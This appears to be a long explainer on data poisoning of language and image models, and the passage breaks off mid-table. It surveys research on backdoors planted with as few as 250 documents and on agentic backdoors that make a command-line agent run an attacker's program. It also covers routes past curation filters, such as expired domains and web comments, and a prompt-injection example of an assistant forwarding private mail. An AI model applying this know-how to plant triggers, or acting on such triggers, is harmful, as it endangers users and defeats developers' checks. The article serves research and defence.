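# Data poisoning of AI systems as security threat, commercial tactic and protest

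## What does it mean to poison an AI system?

Data poisoning means adding or altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. The practice is about as old as the spam filters that learn from their users' mail. It has a much larger target now because developers train language and image models on material that strangers have put on the web. Security researchers have mostly written about poisoning by criminals, competitors and hostile governments. Artists, website owners and organised opponents of AI have since taken up the same techniques, and they describe what they are doing quite differently.

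Most of the vocabulary of data poisoning comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The field's standard reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### From web page to assistant

The training data for a language model starts with a web crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves copies of the text. Developers add books, code and other collections. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nobody reads that much, and anyone who can publish a page or post in a forum can put text where a crawler may pick it up. Image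 models learn from pictures paired with descriptions, and the dataset is often only a list of labels and links to pictures on other people's servers. This creates an extra weakness, because anyone who buys one of the linked web domains can decide what later downloaders get from it.

Much of a raw crawl is junk, so developers run it through a curation pipeline, a sequence of filters that extracts readable text and discards low-quality pages. The remaining text is the pretraining corpus. Outsiders cannot control the filters, but they can supply text that goes into them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks planted text through crawling, extraction and filtering, since a document that is filtered out cannot affect any model. An attacker may not need to get many documents through, as researchers have planted a hidden behaviour with as few as 250.

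The next step is pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. This repeats across the corpus. (Many image models instead learn to recover a picture from noise, guided by its description.) Outsiders don't take part in this step, but they can still influence the model because text they published may already be in the corpus. If a page is taken off the web after the model has trained on it, its effect on the parameters remains.

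A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers, collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and train it to produce the kind people prefer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) separates attacks on pretraining from attacks on these later stages, which work but assume access that an arbitrary person on the web does not have. The distinction is not quite that clean, because developers may gather post-training material from large numbers of people, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, and a dishonest annotator already has access. Post-training also does not reliably remove behaviour learned earlier. *Agentic Backdoors* cites experiments from 2025 in which behaviour planted during pretraining persisted after training on both good answers and preferences.

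Finally, the developer deploys the model, now usually with a search tool. When a user asks a question, the system searches for relevant pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can influence the model's answers at this stage too, and most easily here, because a page only needs to rank well in a search, though this does not change the model's parameters.

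### What counts as poisoning

That last point separates poisoning from several things that press reports confuse with it. In a poisoning attack somebody changes the training data, and through it the model. (Someone who alters the parameters directly, or publishes a doctored model for others to download, commits what NIST calls model poisoning, a different problem.)

Evasion alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing an image classifier to misidentify the signs. The classifier had been trained properly and would still have identified signs without stickers correctly.

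Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. A model can therefore follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email as though the application's developer had written it. NIST calls the attack direct when the user carries it out, and indirect when a third party plants the instruction in material that the system will later read. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user, whose assistant might forward private mail to someone else.

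Retrieval manipulation means planting content that an already trained AI system will find and repeat when it searches the web. The content can simply make a claim, without including any instructions to the model. NIST has no separate category for this. The closest technique it lists is "knowledge base poisoning", the insertion of doctored documents into a system's reference library, which it classifies as indirect prompt injection. That name has probably added to confusion in the press about what counts as poisoning.

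The distinction determines what a given piece of evidence can prove. When a chatbot repeats a false story, the model may have learned it during training, or the system may have retrieved it just before answering. A retrieved story drops out of the answers once the page drops out of the search results, while a learned one may stay until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A tester can often tell which happened by asking again with the search tool switched off. The same page can also reach a chatbot both ways, first through search and later through training, and its author may not know or care which one worked.

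### What a poisoner can want

NIST classifies poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance until it is of little use. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker adds training examples with wrong answers. Label flipping can require poisoning a large share of the training data, and the developer usually notices because the model scores worse on ordinary tests.

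Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs without changing it on others. It might alter how a classifier labels one person's photograph or one family of malicious software, or how a language model answers questions about a particular company. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the chosen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

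A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be any word, string or pattern the attacker chooses. In the first example, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a trigger in text can be a specific token, a whole sentence or even a style of writing, and that the model stays accurate on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors are harder to use than other forms of poisoning because the attacker must first gain access to the training data and then get the trigger into an input once the model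 is in use, but anyone who knows the trigger can choose when to activate the behaviour.

With language models, the line between a targeted attack and a backdoor blurs. If the trigger is a rare string of characters, only the attacker will type it. But if the trigger is a politician's name, thousands of people will set it off unknowingly, and the result looks much like targeted poisoning.

### The spam filters

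Data poisoning started with email. In August 2002 Paul Graham published an essay, "A plan for spam", which popularised spam filters that learn. The user marks messages as spam or good, and the filter counts how often each word appears in each group. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) explains that the filter then usually ignores words that are about equally common in both groups and uses Bayes's rule to combine the others into one probability that a new message is spam.

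Suppose a spam filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 good ones. The word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam messages (1%) and 50 of the good ones (5%), so it counts as evidence of good mail by 5 to 1. Someone then sends the user 100 more spam messages, all containing "invoice", and the user marks them as spam. The word now appears in 110 of 1,100 spam messages (10%) and still in 5% of good ones, so it counts as evidence of spam by 2 to 1. If spam and good mail are equally likely to begin with, and the filter considers only this word, the probability that a message containing "invoice" is spam rises from one in six to two in three, and real invoices begin to land in the junk folder.

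The attacker wrote fewer than 5% of the 2,100 messages and never broke into anything. The user correctly labeled the new messages as spam. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes the same trick and says that such filters are "trained by the bad guys". It adds that the attack is less effective against words with a long history in the user's good mail. If "invoice" had appeared in 500 of the 1,000 good messages, the same 100 spam messages would have left it as evidence of good mail, still by 5 to 1. The words at risk are those about to become common, such as the title of a political film just before its release.

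The first experiments called poisoning were evasion by today's definitions, since they disguised messages and did not set out to change what the victim's filter had learned. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two ways of getting spam past POPFile, a filter he had written. Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls both in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* The first added random words to a message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second used a hidden image that reported back whenever a message reached the reader. After 10,000 messages to one user, a second filter trained on those reports had found a small set of words that worked, though blocking remote images was enough to stop this method. Lowd and Meek also worked on spam filters in this period, and NIST classes that work as evasion too.

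Stern, Mason and Shepherd described real poisoning the same year in a technical report from Dalhousie University. They added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The share of actual spam in the filter's spam folder fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, but Graham-Cumming's account suggests that the Dalhousie report was earlier.

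In 2006 Guillion and Graham-Cumming found a way to get spam past a filter and also make the filter reject legitimate mail. They padded three spam messages with everyday words, each repeated 1,000 times. Unlike most filters, POPFile counted every repetition, so it let the messages in. When the user corrected the error, the filter learned that the everyday words were strong signs of spam, so it then rejected a harmless note from a correspondent.

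Researchers disagreed about how much these attacks threatened working filters. Graham-Cumming tried flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one meaningless word, to dilute the evidence from real spam words. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 ordinary spam messages delivered, and concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". But two years later, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more targeted version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails, which a company bidding against a rival might find more useful than breaking the whole filter.

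### Threat models and framing

Nelson and colleagues could quantify the danger because they had specified what their attacker could do. Security researchers call a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do a threat model. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an influential 2012 paper about a common type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. The paper concedes that the second assumption is generally unrealistic but defends it as a way to analyse the worst case. At the other extreme, someone who posts a web page hoping that a language model will be trained on it usually cannot check whether it was, because few developers publish details of their data.

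Framing, a looser notion, is the choice of who counts as the attacker and the victim, what counts as the harm, and what remedy follows. People's interests have shaped it from the start. When Graham-Cumming surveyed opinion in 2006, he noticed that two companies selling non-Bayesian spam filters said poisoning worked, while Paul Graham and a company selling a Bayesian filter said it hardly worked.

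Suppose a web page falsely claims that an image generator leaked its users' private photographs. A crawler copies the page, and a model later trained on it repeats the claim to people who ask about the product. The technical part of the threat model is the same whoever wrote the page. The author can publish on the web, knows nothing about the developer's filters, and wants to change one answer.

If the author works for a foreign government with its own AI industry to promote, officials will call the page disinformation, treat the public as the victim, and talk about exposing the network behind the page and perhaps imposing sanctions. If a marketer at a rival firm publishes the same sentence, the matter becomes only a commercial dispute, in which the maker of the generator has lost sales and wants compensation. If the author is an illustrator whose drawings the company used for training without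 asking her, the company can still call her an attacker. She will answer that the company took her work first, that the page is a protest, and that the remedy is consent or payment, while the company would prefer a better filter. Her grievance does not make the sentence true, and a user who believes it is just as wrong about the product.

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". Read literally, this makes an artist who alters her own pictures to mislead a model an adversary. Yet Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that artists use such tools, of which Nightshade is the best known, to protect copyright, and warn that the tools "may become harmful in the hands of people with malicious intent". They attribute malice only to later users, although the altered pictures have the same effect on a model trained on them whatever the intent.

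## How much poisoned data does it take to change a large model?

The effect of data poisoning depends on how much altered material gets into the training data. Researchers have planted a simple backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents. More elaborate behaviour has taken far more, and clean post-training has almost erased some planted behaviours while leaving others intact. Researchers at first usually measured the dose as a poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data. There is now good evidence that for some attacks the number of poisoned documents matters instead. This is worse for developers of large models, because attackers using these attacks don't need to write more documents as the training corpus grows.

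### Expired domains

Until 2023, most papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could tamper with the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested this assumption on ten image datasets. Each was a list of links to images, with captions or people's names, and some of the linked domains had expired and could be bought. The researchers calculated that for $60 a year, someone could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or the same share of the larger COYO-700M.

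The buyer of a lapsed domain could not have changed the captions, so the researchers tested whether changing the pictures alone was enough. They altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. In 60% of tests, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted. When they tried to get a chosen picture flagged as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also found that people were still downloading these datasets. They bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

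This route is now mostly closed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added digital fingerprints, which let a downloader detect a changed file. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without them. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator, whose server answered every image request with an advertisement.

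The researchers described a second way to poison training data, through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, so a false edit can survive in a copy made before volunteers revert it, even if they do so within minutes. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way.

### From a share to a number

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used the estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia to justify how much data they poisoned. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their training corpus, so such an attacker could reach about 0.27% of the corpus, and they chose to poison 0.1%. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and planted one of four behaviours in each model. Three were backdoors, which used a trigger to make the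 model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or get a particular fact wrong.

The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data, using good answers and preferences. Three of the behaviours persisted. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, where the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. It worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it still worked when the researchers cut the poison rate to 0.001%.

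Large models look safe if poisoning them requires a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 100 million tokens to poison a corpus of 100 billion, and 11 billion tokens to poison a corpus of 11 trillion. Few attackers could write that much, let alone get it onto pages that a crawler will copy. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suspected that attackers don't need a fixed percentage. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the larger models in this half were trained on more data. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes,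 were trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without first turning the pretrained model into an assistant. Each poisoned document started with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. They scored the attack by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

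The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model on more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a second behaviour. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, but success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model learns from before each update to its parameters. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates matters as well as the number of examples.

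Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, and fitted this formula to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. The success rate stays constant if 0.86^k shrinks as fast as the logarithm of n grows. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies the logarithm by 5/3, and each extra poisoned example multiplies 0.86^k by 0.86, so three or four extra poisoned examples offset a hundredfold increase in the data. The formula for pretraining does not depend on n. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general shape.

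The evidence on whether such backdoors last is much weaker. The researchers briefly trained models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and its success rate in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%. But this was an unusually direct remedy, because it trained the models against the exact behavior the backdoor caused. The researchers did not test the gibberish backdoor after post-training.

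### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. A stranger on the web has to get them past a crawler and a curation pipeline first, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* contains an estimate of the odds. The imagined attacker runs software that posts comments on other people's web pages. The chance that any one page ends up in the corpus with the comment on it is the product of three probabilities:

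P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to build many corpora. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of them. The other two come from a test in which they replaced real comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Rules on length, repetition and similar features then passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three steps.

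At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Automated software can manage that, and it can skip most of the pages because they have no comment section. Only about 6,400 would take a comment.

In other ways, the estimate overstates what an attacker could do. In a larger count of pages with comment sections, only 23% let people post without an account, and spam protection not visible in a saved page would block some attempts. The calculation also assumes that the crawler returns to the page after the comment appears. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming anyone. They also tested only one curation pipeline.

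A bigger problem with combining the 0.13% and the 250 is that neither paper shows that 250 short, fluent comments would plant anything. The threshold of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of gibberish. The comments averaged 37.5 words and were fluent English, which is partly why they got through the filters.

Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of them, while gibberish survived in 1.2%. Harmful answers mostly survived, but the trigger attached to them did so in only 6.7% of pages, and a backdoor without its trigger is useless to the attacker. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the poison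 that worked for Souly and colleagues but let through most ordinary-looking propaganda.

Advertising also puts a stranger's words on other people's pages, but it turned out not to be a workable way to poison training data. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software does not do. The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with software that runs the code. Most of the advertisements loaded, but inside frames that the text extraction could not read. The little advertising text it could read came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

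### Backdoors in agents

A poisoned model that acts as an agent, running commands on its user's computer, could do more damage than one that only produces gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies this case. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents. They then turned the models into command-line agents through three stages of clean post-training, using good answers, then preferences, then automatically marked practical tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

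The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The second was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on one company's computers, so that the victim's own request would set off the backdoor. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test task and counted a success if the agent issued the planted command at least once. With the natural trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

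Counting a success in any of 32 tries makes a backdoor look stronger than testing it once would, but the measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users. If the tries are independent, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries implies that the agent issues the command on at least 8% of single tries on average. For the smallest model, with a success rate of 13.1% over 32 tries, the minimum is 0.4%.

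Post-training did not weaken the backdoor. In the largest model, with the natural trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Right after pretraining, the model rarely issued the planted command because it had not yet learned the format agents use for commands. The backdoor began to work once the model learned that format from clean post-training examples. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

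Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked far better than those that imitated conversations between a user and an agent, which reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the natural trigger. Ordinary prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

These results only partly agree with the figure of 250 documents. When the researchers cut the dose for the rare string in the largest model to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 20.0% at the full dose in the same series of runs. An intermediate dose gave 0.8%, probably because of noise, as each dose was run only once. So a backdoor can still have some effect at very low doses, but making a model take a specific action requires much more poison than making it produce gibberish. The researchers did not try lower doses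 with the natural trigger.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

*Agentic Backdoors* suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. The training experiments in *Computational Propaganda* appear to point the other way.

Researchers trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text containing claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so a little over half the time. At a poison rate of 0.1%, poisoning raised the figure by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

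| Work | Models | Planted behaviour | Poison | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 600M to 7B parameters, all on 100B tokens | Gibberish, repeating instructions, harmful compliance, false or biased beliefs | 0.1% of tokens; 0.001% enough for gibberish | All but harmful compliance persisted |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B, on 6B to 260B tokens | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Not tested |
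| *Computational Propaganda* | 65M to 1.3B, on about 40 tokens per parameter | Preference for one company | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Faded, especially in larger models |
| *Agentic Backdoors* | 0.6B to 4B, all on 100B tokens | Running a planted command after a trigger | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents | Persisted, especially in larger models |

The doses in the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. In the agent experiments, every model was trained on the same amount of text and so received the same amount of poison. In the company experiments, larger models were trained on more text, so at a given poison rate the largest received 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Comparing models that received similar amounts of poison corrects for this. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 11 times as much text as the 65-million-parameter one, so at a rate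 of 0.01% it received about as much poison as the smaller model did at 0.1%, a little under 3 million tokens in each case. Before post-training, the effect was 17.6 points in the larger model and 18.6 in the smaller one. Afterwards, it was 2.7 and 7.4 points, respectively. The larger model lost more of the preference even though the doses were about equal, so the difference in dose does not account for the result.

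The experiments also measure success differently. An agent that issues the planted command once in 32 tries counts as a success, so a weak tendency can produce a high score. The company experiments compare probabilities directly, so a weak tendency shows up as a small number. They use only 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies. That is too few to read much into a two-point gap between models, but the overall decline with size is clear enough.

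The results most likely conflict because the planted behaviours differed. Clean post-training contains a great deal of ordinary conversation, which may well disturb a general preference about how to answer questions. It contains nothing about what to do when a certain file path appears, so it does not correct a rule planted for that case. If larger models learn more from all their training data, they will learn more from both the poison and the clean conversations, and the outcome will depend on whether the two overlap. The harmful-compliance backdoor that disappeared in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation, since safety training deals with harmful requests directly. So does the language-switching backdoor that faded once a model had been trained to answer German questions in English.

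But Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences between products, and these persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relation to size. This may be because their post-training data was different. A much better test than comparing separate papers would be to plant a preference and a command in the same models, then give them the same post-training.

### When the count matters and when the percentage does

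In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied a different kind of harm, the fall in a model's general quality as the poison rate rises. They trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with and without poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate. The exponent a varied with model size and changed during training, and it was generally not a whole number.

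This was a surprise because, by a simple argument, a should be 2. When a model has fitted its clean data as well as possible, its error is at a minimum, so a small change to its parameters raises the error in proportion to the square of the change. A little poison changes the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the damage should be proportional to ε².

To explain the discrepancy, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler problem, a linear regression with many features in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner limits each example's influence to a level τ. A low limit discards useful information from the extreme examples, while a high limit lets each poisoned example do more harm. The best limit balances these two effects and depends on how much clean data there is for each feature.

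If clean data is scarce, a feature has only a handful of clean examples, and one poisoned example can shift it by an amount proportional to the limit τ, which adds error proportional to τ² to the squared error. The poison rate ε determines only how many features are affected, so the total harm from poison is proportional to ετ². The error from information lost to the limit is proportional to τ^(−q), where a higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. With the best choice of τ, the damage is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

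If clean data is ample, every feature has many clean examples, which dilute the poison. The poison then shifts each feature by only ετ, which adds (ετ)² to the error. The error from lost information also takes a different form, and with the best limit τ, the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

With q = 2, the two exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a tenth when clean data is scarce, and to a hundredth when it is plentiful.

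The theory does not cover backdoors, and the link between its regression and real language models is a hypothesis. Still, the reasoning suggests when the number of poisoned documents matters and when their percentage does. A rare trigger is an extreme case of scarce clean data. If it appears nowhere in the clean text, the model learns about it only from the 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. More clean text does not dilute them, so their number matters rather than their percentage.

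Suppose instead that an attacker wants to change what a model says about a company that a million clean documents already discuss. Now 250 poisoned documents are about 0.025% of the relevant text, and if the corpus grows tenfold, the attacker probably needs ten times as many. It makes sense here to measure the poisoned documents as a percentage of the text on that subject. The spam filters of the 2000s were similar, since a word that had often appeared in good mail was hard to poison. For damage to a model's general quality, the natural measure is the percentage of the whole corpus.

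None of these papers properly tests the case of the well-known company. The closest evidence comes from the base models in *Computational Propaganda*. Between the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models, the amount of poison predicted the effect better than its percentage of the training data did, but the amount was a less accurate predictor for some other pairs. The amount may have mattered more because the web contains plenty about Citroën and Renault but few direct statements that one is better than the other, so little text contradicted the poison.

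### Frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 500 billion parameters. That is 42 times as many, and 260 billion is 43 times the smallest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. Assuming that 250 documents would still be enough therefore means extrapolating across a range about as wide as the one they tested. The agent experiments stopped at 4 billion parameters. The researchers found no sign that the trend with model size was levelling off and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to check.

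Frontier models are also trained differently in ways that could matter. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and *Agentic Backdoors* leaves open how that stage would affect the poison. The planted command was a fixed string, and none of these studies planted behavior that has to adapt to its surroundings, such as inserting a subtle security flaw into whatever program a coding agent is writing. There is no good basis for estimating how much poison that would take.

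Each team also tested only part of the attack, and none put poison on the open web and later found its effects in a commercial model. Carlini and colleagues bought real domains but served no poison from them. The comments in *Computational Propaganda* never appeared on a public page, and the other teams mixed the poison into the training data themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggested a safer experiment, in which developers would plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and see which remained at the end.

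## Why did researchers treat the poisoner as the enemy?

These researchers call the poisoner an attacker, even when the poison only makes a model favor Citroën over Renault. The word comes from computer security and implies that the system deserves protection. Few people would dispute that for a spam filter, but many would for a face recognition system that police use at a demonstration, or an image generator trained on artists' work without their permission.

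### Borrowed from computer security

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) set out much of the vocabulary that later researchers used. Their main example was an intrusion detection system, which learns from network traffic to tell break-ins from normal activity. They classified attacks on such a system in three ways. First, a causative attack (now called poisoning) changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the system. Second, an attack may aim at one particular case or at any case. Third, it may violate integrity, by getting a break-in classified as normal, or availability, by causing so many errors that the system becomes useless.

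These definitions assume that the learner is doing something worthwhile. That was reasonable for intrusion detection, since someone who mistrained the detector probably did want to break into the network. But researchers later applied the same scheme to every kind of learner. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) examines machine-learning systems in general for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) bases its goals on the same three. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, introduces threat models with Sun Tzu's advice to know the enemy and is organised around three rules: know your adversary, be proactive, and protect yourself. All of this advice is for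 whoever builds the system rather than the people it classifies.

The adversary also has an older and more innocent origin in theory. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) notes that most accounts of the field start with spam filters, but traces it back to theoretical work that Michael Kearns published in 1993. That work, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studied a learner that receives a correct example with probability 1 − β and, with probability β, any example an adversary chooses. The adversary had unlimited computing power and knew both what the learner was trying to learn and its current state.

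The errors Kearns and Li mention come from careless teachers and faulty equipment. Kearns and Li modeled errors as the work of an adversary because they did not want to assume anything about how errors arise, and a learner that copes with the worst possible examples will cope with the rest. Their adversary represented the worst case, so it needed no motive and implied no disapproval.

Even in security, the poisoner did not have to be the attacker. Barreno and colleagues suggested that a defender could feed false information to an attacker who was trying to work out how the detector made its decisions. They noted that this would reverse the roles, putting the attacker in the position of a poisoned learner. But the aim was still to protect the network.

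### Attacks by the people a system watches

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, challenged the assumption. They start with the police forces, employers and landlords who use face recognition to watch people who have less power than they do and often cannot opt out. Clearview AI, which built a face search tool from photographs scraped off the web, required anyone opting out to send an image of their government identification. People who object to such a system may have only technical ways to resist it, and anyone who uses them is an attacker in security terminology.

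In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues asked who it should be safe from. A face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that works against the robber also works against the protester.

They give three examples of useful attacks, none of which is poisoning. Someone can test whether a model's training data included a particular photograph, which might help the person pictured to sue. Photographers can alter pictures of a protest so that software does not recognise the faces. If a lender keeps its model secret, extracting the model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender.

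Albert and colleagues also worry that defences lead to escalation. In their scenario, dissidents wear masks and the state buys software that can recognise partly covered faces. The dissidents then try clothing printed with patterns that confuse the software, and later specially made glasses. Eventually the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched. The scenario also only partly supports their concern, because the dissidents' attacks drive the escalation as much as the state's defences do.

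The researchers' remedies come from campaigns against commercial spyware. Companies that sell machine-learning systems would commit to human rights standards, refuse customers with poor records, and decline to strengthen a system against people such as protesters resisting an authoritarian government. The researchers also want systems to log attacks, which fits poorly with the other proposals because a government could use the log to find the protesters. They concede that voluntary measures have struggled to restrain the spyware industry.

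The argument is strongest when a person is hiding from a system that watches them. A protester's glasses affect only how the software identifies that protester. Poisoning changes the model for everyone who uses it, including people who have done the poisoner no harm, so it needs a further justification.

### Ninety-one papers from one conference

A year later, in *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how widely researchers shared the assumption. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. These statements gave some evidence of what the authors valued.

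The researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust", "poison" and "attack". They found 154 papers and kept the 91 that dealt with interference in how a model works or with defences against it. The conference had given 16 of these a special distinction, and all four researchers drew up their questions after reading most of those 16. They each then coded the 16 independently, and two of them coded each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion.

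Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement. The two main questions gave these results:

| Assumption in the statement | Holds it | Does not hold it | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
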